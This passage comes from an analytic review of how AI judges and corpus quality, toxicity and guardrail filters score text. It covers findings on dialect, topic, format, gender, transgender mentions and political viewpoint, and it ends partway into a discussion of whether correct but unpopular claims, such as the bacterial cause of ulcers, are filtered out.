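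The experiment also measured only what post-training adds. A judge could already favour predictable text after pretraining, as the OLMo-2 base model seemed to, so the result does not contradict Wataoka and colleagues' findings about fully trained judges. Models of this size may behave differently from the 70-billion-parameter judge behind FineWeb-Edu. Because each pair combined stories from different training stages, the researchers could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

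They tried to solve this last problem by using a single model to write both more and less predictable stories. Making its word choices more random made the stories harder to predict but also less coherent. The two researchers read four pairs, each with an ordinary story and a less predictable one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the ordinary story every time, so a judge would have been right to mark down the stranger ones. But human writing can be hard for a model to predict without being incoherent, as with a clear page in Scots.

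### Length, authority and tone

Judges have other biases that could lower the scores of unconventional pages. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven models score answers one at a time from one to ten, then score versions with the same content but different surface cues. Each cue had one version meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it. The table gives the average score changes for Llama-3.1-8B across nine benchmarks.

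| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of earlier reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Academic-style citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Adding a few neutral, scholarly terms to change the tone, or a few explanatory phrases to add length, raised scores only slightly. Inserting a plausible citation made almost no difference on average, though it added 0.21 points on questions about medical research. Unfavourable cues generally had larger effects. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the more easily swayed judges. In the main test, unfavourable cues lowered the scores it gave by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.1.

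The largest loss came from a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. A heterodox page could carry a similar cue if its author admits that most experts disagree, or if hostile comments appear below the text. It is debatable whether being swayed by such a cue is a bias, since other readers' opinions can be evidence of quality. Xu and colleagues count it as one because the answer had not changed.

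Judges also differ in the length they prefer. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, Zephyr's final model favoured longer stories when asked which was better, while OLMo-2's favoured shorter ones.

Some judges even overvalue unusual information. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases automatically by having one model rewrite the worse of two answers to exploit a suspected weakness, then checking whether the judge made more mistakes. The biases it found raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven models. One was a "novelty bias", a tendency to treat new or unusual information as more important or accurate than familiar information. A filter with this bias might be too generous to some heterodox claims.

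### From chatbot answers to web pages

None of these studies measured familiarity bias on web documents. Most compared pairs of AI answers or stories, whereas a corpus filter usually scores one page at a time against a list of criteria. That difference probably weakens the bias. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored answers separately. Tutone and colleagues scored texts one at a time and still found a large preference for AI writing, but they asked about creativity, which is much vaguer than FineWeb-Edu's questions about school curricula.

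The bias could matter more for web pages, because they vary far more in predictability than stories written by similar models. *The Dialect Tax* found a perplexity gap between tweets in African American Vernacular English and their standard rewrites that corresponds to a difference in surprise of about 1.06. Only about one in twenty of the story pairs that OLMo-2 judged differed by more than 0.91. If the bias keeps growing with the size of this difference, it could be negligible between two chatbot stories but noticeable between a page in dialect and a page in textbook English.

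The closest evidence from web pages is the experiment that rewrote FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, but it did not separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of style and clarity.

To test this directly, researchers could have an AI judge score human-written web pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions and have people rate the same pages by the same criteria. They could then check whether perplexity still predicts the judge's score among pages of similar length that people rated equally.

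## Do filters remove minority dialects?

Several audits have run real filters on real text, and most found that the filters scored writing in minority dialects lower than writing in standard English, or removed it more often. But pages in different dialects also tend to differ in subject, length and genre, so it is much less clear to what extent the dialect itself causes the difference.

### Early audits

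*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its list of bad words, using a statistical dialect detector to label each page. The detector was trained on 60 million tweets, and census data for the places they came from, to recognise words typical of different ethnic groups in the United States. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American Language (also known as African American English or African American Vernacular English), 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English.

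One likely reason is that the list included a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) documents a separate problem, which is that filters can also remove standard English that merely mentions a minority. But the list explains little of how rare the dialect is in C4. African American Language made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

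Quality filters work differently from word lists. OpenAI had described the filter for its 2020 model GPT-3 but had not released it, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy, a simple classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random crawled pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from large schools or from schools in wealthy, urban or well-educated areas.

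Each of these effects was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose by one point when local home values doubled, when the school was four times as large, or when the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

The students' choice of topic mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. The analysis of schools did not adjust for topic or length, so students in wealthy areas may score higher partly because of the topics they choose.

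The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference between those from reliable and unreliable outlets. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored worse than ordinary fan fiction. So the gap between schools is unlikely to arise because the filter detects accuracy or good writing.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range of authors. The researchers collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they simulated dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, the copy of GPT-3's filter dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.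 Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower under all five quality models tested.

Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organizations' pages, even when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. A set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay for professional editing and filters might penalize colloquial language. But organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and the filters did not simply favour a polished corporate style.

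### Sixteen filters and one dialect

Unlike those audits, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI judge. It focused on a single dialect, African American Language, which many but not all African Americans use. The dialect has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". The researchers compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for the variety that schools and newspapers usually treat as standard.

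They first ran the dialect detector from the C4 audit on 12 open corpora. The table shows some of their results.

| Corpus | Filtering | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word list | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Rules, then a classifier trained on examples | 0.01% |
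| FineWeb-Edu | Rules, then a classifier trained on an AI judge's scores | 0.0009% |

The share of documents labelled African American Language generally falls as filtering gets stricter. However, the corpora draw on different crawls, and the figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from a sample and could be between 0.09% and 0.27%. The best comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. The ratio of their shares suggests that a document with this label was about a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the educational filter.

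Deas and colleagues then tested 16 individual filters on more than 235,000 documents from RedPajama-v2, half in each variety. The filters included the DCLM classifier, a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, AskLLM, and QuRating, which uses an AI judge to rate text on four criteria. Thirteen of the 16 gave African American Language lower scores on average.

The 16 filters include QuRating's four criteria, counted separately, so the results are less independent than they look. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognize text like Wikipedia's. Only the third could be among the six scores that came from AI judges or models trained to imitate them, so at least five of those six counted against the dialect.

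With so many documents, even a trivial difference in average scores would be statistically significant. The researchers also did not count how many documents would pass each filter's threshold, and a strict threshold can turn a small average gap into a large difference in the share of documents kept. Length also complicates the comparison, because the documents in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that most quality models favour longer text.

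### What the detector picked out

A bigger problem is that much of the text labelled as African American Language was not in that dialect. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents that the detector had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the detector scored as 50% to 60% likely to be African American Language, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The detector was trained on tweets, and a page full of rappers' names may contain more of the words that raise its score than ordinary speech does.

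The filter test used only documents that the detector classified as dialect with at least 80% confidence. In C4, annotators confirmed that about 30% of such documents were dialect. If the rate in RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents in the test were not dialect, and some were keyword spam that filters are meant to remove. The one-in-thirty figure for FineWeb-Edu has the same weakness.

Even text with real features of the dialect was often unnatural. The annotators thought that 51% of the documents they confirmed as dialect in the finished C4 probably did not come from native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of all documents labelled as African American Language in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, and the detector also picked up a text in Hawaiian Creole.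 The annotators judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed on which ones no more often than chance. A model would learn little from such texts about how African Americans speak.

Genre may also explain the low share in FineWeb, because lyrics often break its rules on short lines and closing punctuation.

In a second experiment, the researchers scored three collections of known genre, all in African American Language: transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts, which contain the most natural speech, above both the lyrics and the tweets. Twelve scored tweets above lyrics. Genre can therefore change a text's score a good deal within a single dialect. But the experiment included no transcripts or lyrics in White Mainstream English, so it cannot show whether those would have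 scored even higher.

Both Wikipedia classifiers gave higher scores to the documents labelled as African American Language, although the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that a filter with Wikipedia as its standard will mainly preserve neutral, third-person Standard American English. Subject matter might explain this result too. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, a Wikipedia classifier gave higher scores to pages about music and film, so pages about rappers could have scored well because of their subject.

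### Filters or sources?

Transcripts of natural speech are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that a developer's choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of a corpus more than filtering does. The C4 figures support this, since the dialect would still make up about 0.1% of the corpus if the word list were removed. Many people who speak the dialect also write online in standard English, so even an unfiltered crawl would contain much less of it than the number of speakers suggests.

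FineWeb-Edu's filter, by contrast, started with a corpus in which the dialect was already rare and removed almost all of it. Sources limit how much dialect a corpus can contain, but a strict filter can still remove most of what is there. This loss reflects conventionality bias only to the extent that the removed pages were clear explanations by people who write "he running", rather than lists of rappers' names.

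Texts with the same content in both dialects already exist, but so far researchers have mostly used them for purposes other than testing filters. Yang used a set of reasoning problems written in both dialects and found that, across nine models, perplexity was about 1.75 times as high for the African American Language versions. A perplexity filter would therefore probably penalize those versions, though less than it would penalize tweets, where the gap was wider. Classifiers and AI judges need to be tested separately.

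Yang also tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a question in standard English and once after the same question in African American Language. For eight of the ten, average scores differed between the dialects, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. With the models pooled, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm questions and for African American Language on planning questions, and all the differences were small. If AI judges behave like reward models, they may treat dialect inconsistently instead of consistently penalising minority dialects.

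### AI judges and the dialects of England

Another way to test AI judges is to check whether they agree with people who speak the dialect. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, did this for African American Language and three regional dialects of England: Yorkshire English, Cornish English, and Geordie, the dialect spoken around Newcastle. They used West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands closely related to English, as a control.

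Four chatbots responded to 1,000 prompts in each variety. Three native speakers then accepted or rejected each response according to six criteria, and five AI judges did the same. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical judge that always gives the same verdict, the one the speakers gave more often.

| Variety | Agreement among speakers (1 is perfect) | Responses that speakers accepted | Average accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of a constant verdict |
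|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American Language | 0.98 | 92% | 84% | 92% |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 28% | 77% | 72% |

Among the English dialects, the AI judges were most accurate on those whose speakers agreed most with each other. Li and de Wynter suggest that dialects with few speakers give models little text to learn from, and that their speakers have less of a shared standard for good writing. Geordie has about 800,000 speakers, while African American Language has more than 30 million.

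On all four English dialects, the judges were right less often on average than if they had given the same answer every time. For Yorkshire English, most of their mistakes must have been rejections of good responses, because speakers rejected only about 3% of all responses, while the judges were wrong on about 20%. The judges must therefore have rejected at least one in six of the responses that speakers accepted.

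These rejections do not show that the judges disliked the dialect. The study had no comparison with standard English, and a response could fail because of an error in computer code or an incomplete answer. Unlike a corpus filter, the study also required responses to be in the right dialect as its first criterion, so a judge might even have rejected some for not being dialectal enough.

The results suggest that an AI judge would struggle to tell good pages in Geordie or Cornish English from bad ones. Training a small judge on speakers' verdicts raised its accuracy on Cornish English from 55% to 70%, but did not help with Geordie. *DialectLLM* (2026), which tested how well models write in different dialects of English, also found AI judges unreliable and attributed this to their lack of linguistic knowledge.

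How a developer presents text to a model may also affect its bias against a dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, studied the negative stereotypes that models attach to tweets in African American Language. The bias was stronger when they gave a model the tweet alongside a version in standard English. Most corpus filters don't compare texts this way.

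### Learners' English and English from Asia

People who learned English as a second language may also write in ways that differ from the text a filter scores highly. Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of GPT-3's filter to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended far more on the essay question. According to their statistical model, an essay with a middling mark would get a filter score of about 74 out of 100 if it discussed whether advertisements exaggerate, but only about 4 if it discussed whether to travel in a group. Test-takers tended to answer the travel question with personal stories.

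This filter's scores therefore seem to depend less on a learner's mistakes than on the essay's subject and its use of personal experience. But non-native speakers wrote all the essays, so the results cannot show whether a native speaker answering the same question would have scored higher.

Lucy and colleagues tested filters on English pages from around the world. Several filters, including some of the language-identification programs that decide whether a page is in English, gave low scores to pages from Asia. One of these programs, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group of pages about industrial products and equipment. But all four language-identification programs still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers adjusted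 for topic and length.

They read the paragraphs that the programs had classed as foreign and found two reasons. Some were in English but full of local names for people, places and products. Others really were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its text in translation. A developer who wants an English-only corpus might reasonably drop the second kind, but the first kind was misclassified. Wealth did not seem to be the cause, as a country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic product.

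Countries with many English speakers also contribute unequal numbers of pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the United States hosts 51% of the pages in C4. India hosts 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because many websites use servers in other countries.

Most of the evidence on regional varieties of other languages concerns finished models. Bui and colleagues found in a 2025 study, reported by AIhub, that language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects. Such models might also rate dialect pages lower when used to filter training data, but this is conjecture. Filtering with the multilingual classifiers of Sabolčec and colleagues did not lower scores on tests of regional knowledge, but a filter could preserve those scores and still drop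 most pages in Bavarian, because pages in standard German cover many of the same facts.

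## Which topics, identities and political views do filters remove?

In the dialect audits, a page's topic often affected its score more than its language did. A filter that scores some topics higher leaves a model with less text to learn from about the others. Filters may also treat text differently depending on the people it mentions or the political view it expresses.

### Topics

The clearest figures come from running two quality filters on the same text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after the usual rule-based filtering and deduplication. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and personal blogs, using small classifiers trained to imitate a large Llama model's labels. They then selected the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and, separately, with the DCLM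 classifier.

Each filter therefore kept 15% of the text overall. The table gives approximate retention rates for some topics, calculated from each topic's share of the text before and after filtering.

| Topic | Kept by FineWeb-Edu classifier | Kept by DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 57% | 31% |
| Health | 33% | 18% |
| Religion | 25% | 18% |
| Politics | 16% | 24% |
| Social life | 4% | 14% |
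| Entertainment | 3% | 16% |
| Games | 3% | 23% |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages on their suitability for classroom use, so it predictably favors science. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and found that science ranked near the top and that a few areas dominated the pages that reached a score of three or four. Style may explain part of the gap between subjects, since rewriting pages on books and literature in the style of Wikipedia raised the scores of nearly three-quarters of them above the original median.

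The choice of topics also accounts for much of this filter's success. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the FineWeb-Edu selection, and it achieved 84% of the filter's improvement in average accuracy on nine benchmarks. The same experiment with the DCLM classifier achieved only 35%, so that filter seems to depend more on which pages it chooses within each topic.

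Training on the pages FineWeb-Edu's filter selected made a model worse at predicting ordinary web text. On held-out web text, perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered pages, 12.9 for one trained on the random mix and 14.7 for one trained on the filter's own selection. Most of the increase therefore came from the filter's choices within topics and formats, which added only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Some of what the filter removed was probably spam, which a model doesn't need to predict well, so these figures don't measure how much worthwhile writing it removed.

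Which topics look valuable depends on the benchmark. When the researchers searched for the best data mix for MMLU, a set of exam questions, science and technology rose to 6.4 times its share of the web. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, science fell to about half its web share, while home and hobbies rose to 2.8 times its web share.

### Scoring form and scoring content

A filter that scores how well a page is written may shift topics much less than one that scores what the page teaches. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of two trillion tokens that the Chinese technology company Meituan built using both kinds of score. A small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings scored each page. The first stage of filtering dropped any page with a low score for writing, coherence, completeness or safety. Later stages favoured pages with high scores for knowledge,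 education, helpfulness and reasoning.

The first stage removed about a third of the pages that reached it. It removed a far larger share than average of adult sites, online communities, games and reference pages, but hardly any pages about religion or clothing. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that most rejected pages failed because of their form, such as garbled text or broken sentences, rather than their accuracy or opinions. But none of the four scores measures accuracy or opinion, so this finding is weak evidence about whether a page's views can affect its score. An AI judge could also rate a forum thread of short replies as incomplete even if it makes perfect sense to its readers.

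To measure the spread of topics, the researchers used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pages on topic i. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of topics, the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied. With 26 topics in all, the effective number was 21.4 before the first stage and 21.5 after it. It fell only when the later stages selected for content, ending at 19.6. Over those later stages, the share of pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 19% to 34%.

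The table compares several corpora on the same measure, using 50 million pages from each. The last column uses a finer division into 105 topics.

| Corpus | Effective topics (of 26) | Effective topics (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 21.7 | 60 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 70 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 67 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 65 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 45 |

FineWeb-Edu is by far the least varied corpus, and its three largest topics make up 48% of its pages. On the finer topic division, however, DCLM, CuraWeb and Dolma 3 are all more varied than the raw crawl, so filtering can spread topics more evenly. The comparison is rough because the corpora use different snapshots and rules. Entropy also measures only the balance between topics, so a corpus could cover all 105 evenly and still contain only one opinion on each.

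Simple rules can also remove specialist subjects. For example, the rule against pages with too few letters removes pages full of formulas. Li, Zhou and colleagues loosened or dropped eight such rules and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rule-based stage. They kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages, whereas the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion. Many of the extra pages were not scientific, and the first model-based stage later removed some of them.

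### Blogs, stories and forums

Not every filter removes personal and conversational writing. The next table gives retention rates by format from Wettig and colleagues' experiment, where the average is again 15%.

| Format | Kept by FineWeb-Edu classifier | Kept by DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style article | 63% | 29% |
| Essays and other professional non-fiction | 31% | 25% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 22% | 48% |
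| Personal blog | 11% | 17% |
| News article | 11% | 6.5% |
| Fiction, poetry and lyrics | 10% | 43% |
| Comments and discussion forums | 8% | 22% |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier reduced the share of blogs, stories and discussions in the text, while the DCLM classifier increased it. Personal blogs were still the largest format in the FineWeb-Edu selection, at 16% of the text. The Reddit answers in DCLM's reference set probably raise the scores of forum pages. DCLM kept news at a low rate, which supports the earlier suspicion, based on a few extreme scores, that its classifier gives news articles low scores.

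Both filters kept very few of the pages where people introduce themselves. The rules had already run, so these figures exclude any poems and chat logs the rules removed.

These rates do not measure conventionality bias, because a typical comment thread may contain less information than a typical encyclopedia article. But the two filters treat fiction and discussion so differently that at least one must be a poor guide to the value of such writing.

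### Mentions of women and men

Developers also filter text to remove hate speech and pornography, and these filters could remove people along with the abuse directed at them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to limiting harmful text:

- using only trusted sources
- collecting pages by a sign of approval, such as votes for a link on Reddit
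- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- lists of blocked sites
- human review
- internal safety policies

The reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no approach to filtering. Recent reports tended to disclose less than those from a few years earlier, and few developers had checked how their filters affected vulnerable groups.

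The researchers then tested seven filters on English pages from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They matched people's names on those pages to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for some ethnic minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

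| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

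The word lists and most of the toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The quality classifiers did the opposite and removed far more text, so the researchers' conclusion that filtering makes women even less visible in training data does not hold for them. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by calculation from the paper's table, 21.2% after C4's word list and 24.7% after the quality classifier trained on pages shared on Reddit. The researchers did not investigate why, but men and women may tend to appear on pages about different subjects.

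Part of the effect on women comes from removing pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. Many developers would want to remove such pages. Other matches were plainly mistakes, such as the phrase "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for a list of hateful terms.

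The quality classifiers could not replace toxicity filters. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences, but less than 10% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful.

Wikidata mostly covers well-known people, and more men and Westerners than others. The results may not apply to text about people who are not famous, or to text that mentions a group without naming anyone.

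### Mentions of transgender people

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to words for groups, including transgender people and people from different regions. They tested four harm filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's conversations for unsafe content. Developers do not normally use guardrails to choose training data, but they could. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

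| System | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people | Mentions men | Mentions women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
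| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Of the sentences about transgender people that any filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8%. The percentages don't show how often filters flag such sentences overall, so they are not removal rates for the web.

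An invented example shows how misleading the difference could be. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 about the second, 50 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, but it removes over six times as many sentences about the second group.

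The published rates are also inconsistent. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would total at least 100%, but they total about 77% for sentences about cisgender people and for sentences about men. The calculation must have included some unflagged sentences, or the researchers must have used different thresholds at different points.

Removal rates from the earlier benchmark confirm that C4's word list removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Among Westerners, the rates are 4.2% for women and 2.3% for men. No comparable figures exist for transgender people.

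The effect also comes largely from one filter, C4's list, which consists mainly of sexual terms. It is the only one of the four filters that flagged mentions of transgender people much more often. HateBase flagged them less often, and the two classifiers hardly distinguished between the groups. The guardrails showed the same pattern as the list, and two of them agreed with it fairly well on which sentences to flag. Sexual vocabulary could explain the pattern in both the list and the guardrails, but the researchers did not compare sentences with similar sexual content, so they could not tell whether sexual content or identity triggered the flags.

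The regional results are weaker still, because fewer than 10,000 sentences mentioned any region and seven of the 17 regions had too few to analyse. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A figure so close to 100% may reflect a batch of similar pages, such as sexual advertisements. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if every sentence were independent, though many sentences can come from one page.

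### What people would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts as toxic, but the students would have kept it.

The 88.5% comes from a sample in which the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These are likely to be borderline cases, so the figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong across the web. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance when both keep nearly everything. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

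The students also applied a lenient standard. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, not to judge whether it would be useful for training. For example, the students cited the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which a developer might well drop as spam.

### Political views

The students would have kept 54 sentences because they expressed a political viewpoint. One of these, which all four filters passed but all three guardrails flagged, accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. Qwen3Guard classed as politically sensitive 22.8% of the sentences that it marked as unsafe but every filter had passed. A developer who used such a guardrail to select training data could therefore remove political text that ordinary toxicity filters leave in.

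Quality filters do not seem to remove politics as a subject. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, both classifiers kept political pages at or above the average rate. But those figures combine all political views, so a filter could keep plenty of political text and still favour one side.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted left- and right-leaning documents in finished corpora. They randomly sampled documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table shows the results for Olmo 3's training stages, from the revised version of the paper.

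| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Dolma 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Mid-training (Dolmino 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On a test set of news articles, the two labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also labelled 14% of neutral articles as political. About 94% of Dolma 3 counts as neutral, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for a good part of the text labelled political. Articles from left-leaning news outlets outnumbered those from right-leaning outlets in all three corpora where the researchers could identify the source, which supports the direction of the imbalance.

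The table compares stages that use different material, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Dolmino 3, the mid-training corpus, is smaller and more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, but it also includes text that developers made for mid-training. The two later stages use chatbot answers rather than web pages that passed a stricter filter, so the jump to 6.28 reflects how people and models wrote or chose those answers.

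The share of political text may have fallen between the first two stages because non-political material was added. That would lower the left-leaning and right-leaning shares but leave the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.66, so if a filter were responsible, it would have removed proportionally more left-leaning text.

Two other corpora in the study, RefinedWeb and The Pile, had ratios of 2.27 and 2.55. Ceron and colleagues call these the least curated of their four pretraining and mid-training corpora. Across eight policy issues, the balance of support and opposition was very similar in all four, with an average correlation of 0.96, and the researchers suggest that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction. That is plausible, but none of the four is an unfiltered crawl, and they come from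 different sources and periods, which could have offset an effect of curation.

A proper test would label pages by viewpoint, run them through a quality filter, and compare how often it keeps opposing views among pages of similar length, format and quality. No such test appears to have been published for left- and right-leaning text or for dissent more generally.

A filter could favour a view because of the format it usually appears in, whatever the opinion itself. Suppose one side of a debate publishes 80% of its text in comment sections and 20% in professional essays, and the other side does the reverse. At the retention rates that Wettig and colleagues' figures imply, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would keep about 13% of the first side's text and 26% of the second's. The DCLM classifier would keep 23% and 24%. A view held mainly by people who don't write for a living could therefore lose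 half its weight relative to the opposing view under FineWeb-Edu, but almost none under DCLM.

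## Are unpopular but correct ideas filtered out?

Most unorthodox claims are wrong, and a developer has little reason to regret losing them, but a few turn out to be right. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. If filters mark down correct claims while they are still unpopular, a model loses them along with the wrong ones.

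No published study appears to have tested this directly. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the instructions developers give AI judges, from multiple-choice questions, and from AI reviews of scientific papers.

### A test with vindicated claims

Ulcers would suit a direct test because both sides left a long written record. Two bacteriologists proposed a bacterial cause in 1875, and the idea kept some support until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. Research on stomach bacteria nearly stopped for the next 20 years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published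 their evidence for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

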